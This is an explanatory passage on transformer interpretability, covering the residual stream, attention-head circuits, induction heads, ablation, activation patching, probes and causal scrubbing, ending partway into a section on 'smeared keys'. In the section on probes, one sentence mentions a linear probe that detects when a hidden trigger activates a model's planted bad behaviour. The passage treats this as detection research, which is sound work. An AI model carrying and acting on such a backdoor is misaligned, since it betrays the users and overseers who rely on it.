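# Induction heads and residual-stream analysis: explaining how transformers use their context

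## How a transformer reads a prompt, and what it means for a prompt to change its computation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those used in ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes) until it predicts the next piece of text well. After training, the weights stay fixed during inference, the stage when the model computes a continuation of a user's prompt.

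Yet a model's behaviour at inference varies greatly with its prompt. Given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will often translate the next English word on the list. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which material in the prompt improves a model's predictions or task performance without changing its weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a model's internal computations to account for its behaviour, explains the use of context partly through induction heads. These are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The field also analyses the residual stream, the running vector through which the parts of the network pass information to one another.

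### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The same word can be split in different ways. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space but otherwise two, "R" and "alph".

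The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and retrieves a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To represent word order, older models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while most current models put positional information into the attention mechanism instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns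 the logits into probabilities, and the next token comes from that distribution.

Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers. It embeds a token and then unembeds it, so its whole computation is the product $W_U W_E$. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It cannot use earlier tokens, so all of a transformer's sensitivity to context comes from the layers between the embedding and the unembedding.

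### The residual stream

The model keeps one vector for each token position, and this vector is the residual stream. No block overwrites it. A block takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^k$ for what the attention block of layer $k$ adds there, and $m_i^k$ for what the MLP of that layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the additions into a single sum:

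$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_i^k + m_i^k \right)$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the token's embedding. Each attention term splits further into one term per head. An attention block is usually described as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one piece per head, multiplying each head's result by its piece, and adding the products gives exactly the same answer. Each head then has its own output matrix and adds to the stream independently of the others.

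Unembedding is linear as well, so it can act on each term of the sum in turn:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U x_i^L = W_U x_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} W_U a_i^k + \sum_{k=1}^{L} W_U m_i^k$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The score of any candidate token therefore breaks down into one number per component. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the logit of "Rome" is 9. An analyst might find that the embedding supplies 1, a certain MLP 5, a certain head 4, and everything else together −1. (The figures are invented.) Few other kinds of neural network allow such clean bookkeeping.

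The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block in real models. Barez and colleagues note that, for a given input, most of this operation folds into the neighbouring weights, and the rest is a common factor that scales every contribution. A more serious limit is that the sum includes only what each component adds directly. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the logit of "Rome" and still be indispensable, because an MLP in layer 10 takes the head's output as part of its input and would compute something else without it. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to intervene in the model and observe how its output changes.

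The stream is also crowded. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Heads partly avoid interfering with each other because each works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. A component's output stays in the stream until a later component removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons specialise in removing earlier outputs.

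### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions. The MLP, layer normalisation and the unembedding each apply the same function at every position. Any information about earlier words in the vector at the last position must therefore have come through a head, which is why research on in-context learning has concentrated on heads.

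A head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). Let $x_i$ be the stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at some position no later than $i$. The head computes

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}} \right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $d$ is the width of the head. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one over all the positions $j$, and $o_i$ is the vector that the head adds to the stream at position $i$.

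The query and key matrices appear only in the formula for the attention weights, and the value and output matrices only in the formula for the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separate parts. The QK part, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV part, $W_O W_V$, determines what information the head copies from those positions into the current one.

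This division causes a mistake in small models. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head can learn to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its OV part then receives only "keep", not the word that attended to it, so it has to raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often in their one-layer models.

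As a thought experiment, they also propose running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model of this kind, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights. A prompt can therefore change a head's output either by redirecting the head's attention or by changing what the residual stream holds at the positions the head already attends to.

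Even one layer supports some in-context learning. In one small model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that they made a token they attended to more probable as the next token. Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the eigenvalues of the heads' OV matrices, which they consider strong evidence of copying but not proof. Induction heads are more capable copiers and appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

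### Two measures of in-context learning

One measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, the share of test items that a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used prompts with ten input–output pairs followed by one new input. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites ("hot: cold", "tall: short" and so on) and end with "early:", where the correct answer is "late".

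Token-loss difference is measured on ordinary text and doesn't require a task. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a better prediction means a lower loss. Loss tends to fall as the model has more context, and token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. If a model's average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference is 0.5. Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same quantity with the sign reversed in 2022, calling it the "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt recommend dropping that name because readers may confuse it with few-shot accuracy.

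Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy measure different things, though they are easy to confuse. A chapter of a novel becomes easier to predict as names recur and the subject becomes clear, which doesn't require working out a task from examples. Ten pairs of opposites take up roughly the first fifty tokens of a prompt, so they end about where the token-loss difference starts to count. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) and found that the heads with a strong influence on few-shot accuracy had little influence on token-loss difference, while induction heads showed the opposite pattern. A claim that a component "drives in-context learning" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

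### Ablation, patching and probes

A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers use them in three basic ways to find out what a component does.

Ablation means replacing a component's output and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network. Zeros can also give later layers a vector unlike any in training, which alone may make the model fail. A component matters if ablating it lowers accuracy much more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. Ablation does not show what the component does, so one that the model needs to complete "The Colosseum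 is in" might process the landmark, statements about location, or simply English. A null result is also only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces chosen activations with those from another. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" once it receives certain activations from "The Louvre is in", those activations carry the identity of the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language. The method finds the parts of the computation that depend on the difference between the two prompts and misses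 the parts they share. Patching activations from a prompt that produces a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are enough to restore it, while patching in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Patching results also give no evidence about prompts unlike the ones compared.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property of the text from the model's activations without changing them. The property might be whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is positive in tone. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in readable form. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising accidental patterns.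 The standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the probes score 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the difference is little evidence that the activations contain the property.

For some purposes, such as safety monitoring, it is enough that a probe can read the information. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected almost perfectly when a hidden trigger had activated a model's planted bad behaviour. To learn whether a model relies on that information, the researcher has to go back to intervention, for instance by deleting the probe's direction from the vector and checking whether the answers change. If they do not, the model may still be using a redundant copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

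### What "the prompt altered the computation" can mean

Writers on language models often say that an instruction, a persona or a set of examples changed how a model computes its answer. This can mean any of three things, some much more valuable than others.

A prompt never changes the model's weights at inference, so it does not change the computation in that sense. A chat product may save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but the notes are then part of a longer prompt. A developer may later train the model on users' conversations, and that separate training step does change the weights.

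It can mean that the activations changed. This is true of practically any two prompts, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final vector at the last position of a model with weights $\theta$. The proof considers the squared distance

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

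as a function of the weights. Every operation in a standard transformer is smooth in a strong sense that mathematicians call real-analytic, so $D$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights misses it with probability one. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to exhibit one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, and such a setting is easy to build: make one head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ and carry that token's identity to the end. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot push the weights onto the thin set in any finite number of steps.

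Experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors. No two coincided in any model or layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.62 apart, while vectors had to be within one millionth of each other to count as identical. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none that coincided. The theorem concerns real numbers, whereas computers round, but even models with heavily rounded weights produced no collisions in their tests. An adversary could still create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding.

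The finding that a system prompt "changes the model's internal representations" is therefore predictable without an experiment, since even a stray comma would change them. Looking at the output instead does not help much, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small modification of the proof extends it from internal vectors to the model's output probabilities. The theorem also makes successful probes somewhat less impressive. If the last vector almost surely identifies the entire prompt, then every property of the prompt is in principle recoverable from it, and a sufficiently powerful probe should succeed. The size and direction of a change in activations can be informative, but neither shows whether the answer depends on that change.

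The claim worth testing is that the answer now depends on something else inside the model. For a component $S$ and a prompt $p$, let $M(p)$ be some score of the answer, such as the probability of the correct token, and let $M(p; S \text{ replaced})$ be the same score after ablation or patching of $S$. Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of the component as the difference:

$$E_S(p) = M(p) - M(p;\, S \text{ replaced})$$

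Comparing $E_S$ across two prompts detects a change in reliance, meaning a difference in which components the answer causally depends on. For example, a model might name the opposite of "early" with probability 0.9 both after ten examples and after a plain instruction to give opposites. If ablating a certain head lowers that probability to 0.2 after the examples but only to 0.88 after the instruction, then the model relies heavily on the head under the first prompt and very little under the second, even though its output is the same.

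The components may also stay the same while the content that passes through them changes. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" plausibly use the same components to recall where a landmark is. Ablation would then show that these components matter equally under both prompts, and only patching would reveal the difference, by changing the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Whether this counts as a different computation is partly a matter of definition, as it is when a calculator adds 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. Adding a sentence before the question saying that in this story the Colosseum is in Oslo could have a different kind of effect. If the model then answers "Oslo", it may have stopped relying on the components that recall the fact and started relying on heads that copy from the prompt. Or it may have recalled "Rome" as before, and a later component overrode it. Both explanations predict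 the same answer, but they predict different results from ablating the components that recall the fact.

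## The induction head in a two-layer model

When a model outputs something from its prompt, some component has to find the right place and copy from it. Elhage and colleagues worked out one way this happens in models small enough to analyse from their weights. These models had two attention layers and no MLPs, with 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

Second-layer heads have the same structure as first-layer heads, but the residual stream they read already contains the first layer's output. A second-layer head can therefore use what a first-layer head has computed, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. To find which pairs of heads compose, they multiplied the weight matrices of each second-layer head by those of each first-layer head and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. The product is close to zero if the later head does not read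 from the directions the earlier head writes to.

Most pairs of heads showed little composition. The exceptions all involved one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads that used its output. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that came next. If a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", such a head at a second "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more probable. If the current token had not occurred before, these heads attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing to the residual stream.

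The first-layer component is a previous-token head, and Elhage and colleagues called the second-layer components induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the name refers to inductive reasoning, in this case inferring that if B followed A once, it is more likely to follow A again. Larger models form induction heads too, but that alone doesn't show that these heads account for most in-context learning.

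The researchers later found that a software bug had distorted their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore a minimal version of what happens even in the model where they discovered it.

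### Why one layer is not enough

Suppose the model should continue the sequence A B C A with B, where each letter stands for a token. A head in the first layer computes its query at the second A from that token and its position, and its key at B from B and its position. B's vector contains no information about the token before it, so the query can't identify B as the token that followed A. The head could still attend from A to B if training had taught it that B often follows A, but it would then rely on a statistic about those two tokens and fail on a new pair.

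One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole-word token " Ralph" and promote "alph" as the next token. This works because the head can predict what should follow "R" from the earlier token alone.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a general limit. Their version of the task requires the model to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the number of dimensions, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. Any one-layer transformer that solves the task must satisfy

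$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$, so its size has to grow in proportion to the input. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number from 1 to $k$. Bob must work out the bit at that position from a single message from Alice. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. The proof then combines their inputs into one sequence. Alice's bits take every second position, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a transformer that solves the induction task must output Bob's bit there.

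With one layer, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over the sequence. Alice can summarise her share of that average in a few numbers per head, which takes roughly $hmp$ bits in total, and Bob can compute the rest himself. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, she would have sent fewer bits than the problem requires. The argument fails for two layers because, by the second layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can contain information about Bob's tokens.

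The theorem describes how model size must grow with input length, so it does not rule out one-layer solutions on short inputs. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers multiply to about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens that fit in the context of the models Elhage and colleagues studied. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that their one-layer models would form no induction heads, which they found by experiment. According to Sanford and colleagues, Alberto Bietti and colleagues also had difficulty training one-layer models on an induction task in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), while two-layer models could learn it.

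### The circuit on A B C A

The previous-token head acts first. At each position, it attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. It writes this to a different subspace from the one that holds the current token, so the vector at B now contains both "this is B" and "preceded by A".

At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the token A. Training has set its weights so that this query matches a key containing "preceded by A". Suppose that the match gives an attention score of 4 and that every other position gets 0. (These scores are invented.)

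| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score from the last A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no earlier token | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | 0 | 0.017 |

After the softmax, the attention weight on B is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0 + e^0 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95$$

The head's OV part then copies the attended tokens, raising each token's logit in proportion to the attention it receives. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 6, the head adds about 5.7 to the logit of B, 0.2 to that of A and 0.1 to that of C.

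The head attends to position 2 because of the token before it, so the attention score doesn't depend on B. B matters only when the OV part copies it. The same weights therefore work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

A score of 4 is enough only because the sequence is so short. Among 1,000 positions with a single match, it would give the match about 5% of the attention, whereas a score of 12 would give it over 99%. If there are several matches, the head splits its attention between them. After A B C A D A, both B and D match, and with scores of 4 each receives about 48%. The task that Sanford and colleagues define allows only D, the more recent continuation, so a head that solved it exactly would also need to give later positions higher scores.

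In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found this circuit, and little else, in a two-layer model with one head per layer. They gave the model a list of items, each followed by a label, then repeated one item and trained the model to output its label. The model had a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 possible positions, so they could lay out the attention scores for every combination. In the first layer, the large scores made each position attend to the one before it. In the second layer, the large scores made a token attend to positions where the first-layer head had retrieved the same token. The output weights then turned the label copied by the second-layer head into the prediction.

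They also analysed a simplified transformer and proved that, under idealised training conditions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these numbers ended up large, one for each step of the circuit. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before. But only induction helps on this task, so a model trained on ordinary text may not have such a simple structure.

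### How one head changes where another attends

A little algebra shows what the second layer makes possible. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$. Write $P$ for the matrix $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head and $M$ for the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the induction head. If the previous-token head attends only one place back, and no other head contributes, the vector at position $i$ after the first layer is $e_i + P e_{i-1}$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

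$$(e_i + P e_{i-1})^\top M\, (e_j + P e_{j-1})$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

- $e_i^\top M e_j$ compares the tokens at the two positions directly. It is the only term that a first-layer head has.
- $e_i^\top M P e_{j-1}$ compares the current token with the token before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the key. In A B C A, this term produces the match at B.
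- $e_{i-1}^\top P^\top M e_j$ is Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output enters through the query.
- $e_{i-1}^\top P^\top M P e_{j-1}$ combines both, comparing the tokens that came before each position.

Heads can also interact through V-composition, in which the later head copies something that an earlier head has already moved. The two heads behave like one "virtual" head that carries information along both steps. Elhage and colleagues removed all such paths at once while holding the attention weights fixed, and the loss changed little, so composition in their two-layer model mattered mainly for deciding where to attend.

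The same kind of link exists in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that has MLPs and more than two layers. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition in GPT-2 between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Attention patterns show where a head attends, but not whether a head that attends to B promotes B. The weights show this effect. For each head, the matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a given token. A head that copies should raise the logit of whatever token it attends to.

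With about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a weighted set of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to this combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a table with nearly all positive ones is unlikely to arise by chance. A convenient summary is

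$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

which is 1 when every eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is positive and near 0 when positive and negative ones balance. The calculation is cheap, because the product $AB$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $BA$, and reordering the matrices reduces the problem to a table of 64 by 64. The same shortcut doesn't preserve the overall size of a matrix, and applying a similar one there caused the bug in the composition diagram.

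An induction head should pass this test on two tables. Its OV table should have positive eigenvalues because the head copies. $W_E^\top M P W_E$, the table for K-composition with the previous-token head, should also have positive eigenvalues because a token's query has to match the record of that same token. All the induction heads in the two-layer model were near the positive extreme on both. The test adds evidence beyond the strong K-composition that first led the researchers to notice these heads. Strong composition only means that the product of the matrices is large, and a large matrix can just as easily have negative eigenvalues.

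A small example shows why the test falls short of proof. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues describe such a table as copying only "on average".

### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also forms induction heads in another way. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions as well as words. In A B C A, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the current vector. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query, so it attends to position 2 and copies B.

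A weight matrix can carry out the shift because moving one place along a sequence can amount to a fixed rotation of the position vector. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head supplies part of the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls the earlier head a duplicate-token head and contrasts it with the previous-token head used in K-composition.

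The two mechanisms can produce identical attention from the second A to B. With K-composition, B's vector already records that A preceded it when the second A appears. With the shifted position, the model searches for the earlier A only when it reaches the second A, and B's vector needs no record of what preceded it. Ablating the previous-token head would therefore disable K-composition but not the shifted-position mechanism. Elhage and colleagues' models could not use the shifted position because they supplied positions only to the queries and keys and never added them to the residual stream. Models with rotary attention, a popular method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys, cannot use it either, for the same reason.

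### The prefix-matching score

Reading a circuit from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and raise that token's logit.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the prefix-matching score as a formula. Take $N$ tokens and repeat them once, so that the copies fill positions $N+1$ to $2N$. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

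$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

For A B C A B C, $N$ is 3 and the sum has two terms. The first is the attention from the second A to the first B, $a_{4,2}$, which was 0.948 in the example above. The second is the attention from the second B to the first C, $a_{5,3}$. The scores are still 4 and 0, but there are now four competing positions instead of three, so this attention is $54.6/58.6 = 0.932$. The head's prefix-matching score is the average of the two, 0.94. The sum leaves out the last C because the token after the first C belongs to the repeated copy.

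On a short sequence, even a head that spreads its attention evenly scores fairly well. Here it would score 0.225, the average of the one quarter of its attention it gives to the right place at position 4 and the one fifth at position 5. With the 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues repeat, the same head would score about 0.0007. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten such sequences.

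A separate score measures copying. To compute it, the head's output on random tokens is converted into logits, the average is subtracted, and only the increases are kept. The score is based on the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Testing on random tokens rules out the possibility that a head relies on word pairs learned in training. In a novel, a head at "Harry" might attend to an earlier "Potter" because "Potter" often followed "Harry" in the training data. Such statistics don't help on random tokens, so the head can find the right place only from the repetition in the prompt. However, random tokens look nothing like the text that models usually process, so a high score shows that a head can do induction but not how much else it does on ordinary prose.

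A high prefix-matching score also does not show that the model's answer depends on the head. The score is computed only from attention weights, so a head could score 0.94 even if later components cancel its output or do not use it, or if a backup head would supply the same output in its absence.

Bajaj and colleagues' ablations show that a head's causal role varies with the model and the task, and can't be predicted from its score alone. They gave models 500 random English words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, then measured the probability of the word that had originally come after it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with the highest-scoring head ablated and 0.0002 with the top 100 ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 0.00065 to 0.00060, although the heads had a higher average score (0.31 against 0.26). Llama gave the right word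 little probability even before ablation, so ablation could not lower it much. When they asked Llama and Qwen models to reproduce short lists, ablating high-scoring heads did more damage than ablating random ones.

### How much the simple account explains

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the two-head account in their own two-layer models. Adam Scherlis describes the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Ablating a head increases the model's loss, and the team measured how much of that increase they avoided by instead replacing the head's attention with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, attending only to the token one place back avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65%. Including matches on two successive tokens, as in A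 B C … A B, avoided a further 10%.

Redwood Research ran a more demanding test using a method called causal scrubbing. Any hypothesis about a component implies that some of its inputs don't matter. The researchers replace only those inputs with values the model computes on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

They applied this to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The test used web text and counted only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. Giving the induction heads inputs from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovered. A score of 0% means the loss was as high as with the unrelated inputs, and 100% means it matched the original model's loss.

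The simple account makes three claims about an induction head. Its query comes only from the current token's embedding, its key only from the previous-token head looking exactly one place back, and its value only from the embedding of the token it copies. Imposing all three recovered just 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then relaxed the account in steps:

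| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical effect of every first-layer head on the current or preceding token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads exactly as they are, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
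| Three of those heads simplified, as if they attended only to the current token, and the fourth handled as in the third row | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a rule for when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account was weakest on the queries. In this model, three first-layer heads attend largely to the current token or to earlier copies of it, so they add a predictable transformation of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads use this transformation, so the bare embedding gives them a poor query. Using three tokens instead of one helped further, probably because a match on several tokens is better evidence of a real repetition.

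The previous-token head also did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head at "ve" skipped both and attended to "I". The head also behaved unusually after "a" and "an" and at full stops. Allowing for a short list of such cases raised the recovery from 86% to 89%.

A higher percentage does not always mean a better explanation, since a hypothesis that leaves every input intact would recover 100% without explaining anything. The version that recovered 91% left four heads unaltered without describing what they contribute, so the researchers looked for more specific accounts, even if those recovered a few points less. The 35% result came from testing whether the query, key and value came only from the sources in the simple account. In this model they drew on several more, so the result does not mean that the heads mostly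 do something other than induction.

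## Do induction heads bring about in-context learning? Evidence from training

The two-layer circuit explains how a model continues a phrase that has already occurred in the prompt. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large transformers, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They measured in-context learning by token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, and later experiments showed that the conclusions depend heavily on this choice.

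The proposal would be implausible if induction heads could copy only exact repetitions, because the right continuation is often a word that the prompt doesn't contain. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that the heads in large models also work with approximate matches. At a token A, such a head would find an earlier token A* with a similar meaning or role, attend to the token B* that followed it, and raise the probability of a token B that resembles B*.

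"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments, using 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. The researchers trained some of the models for the study. These had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. The others had 13 million to 13 billion parameters and came from a series that Anthropic also used for other research. The researchers saved copies of each model throughout training, so they could see when different components and abilities appeared.

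### An abrupt change early in training

The first argument is about timing. In models with more than one layer, token-loss difference rose suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, compared with 1.16 times at 0.15 nats.

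Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, which made a bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues then looked at which predictions had changed. In the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, most of the differences were at repeated words. After the change, the models were much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model that had begun to rely on induction should make this mistake.

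The timing was similar when the researchers trained small models only on books. They found nothing scheduled in the training procedure that would explain the timing, although in the small models the change began while the learning rate was still rising.

Even so, induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. The researchers had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each larger model, compared with 200 of each small one, so they could not time the changes in the larger models precisely. They also note that both changes could have a common cause. The model may be learning at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

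The steady score after the change also does not mean that the same mechanism remains responsible. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, and reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats from a lower starting point may require new mechanisms. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have roughly the same final score, though the larger model predicts tokens better at every position. Most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens, which token-loss difference does not capture.

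### Giving a one-layer model the missing ingredient

For stronger evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. They mixed each key with the previous one, which supplies the information about the preceding token that keys in a one-layer model lack. They call the result a "smeared key":

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

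Here $k_j$ is the original key at position $j$, and $\sigma$ maps the number $\alpha$ to a weight between 0 and 1. Each head has its own $\alpha$, learned in training.

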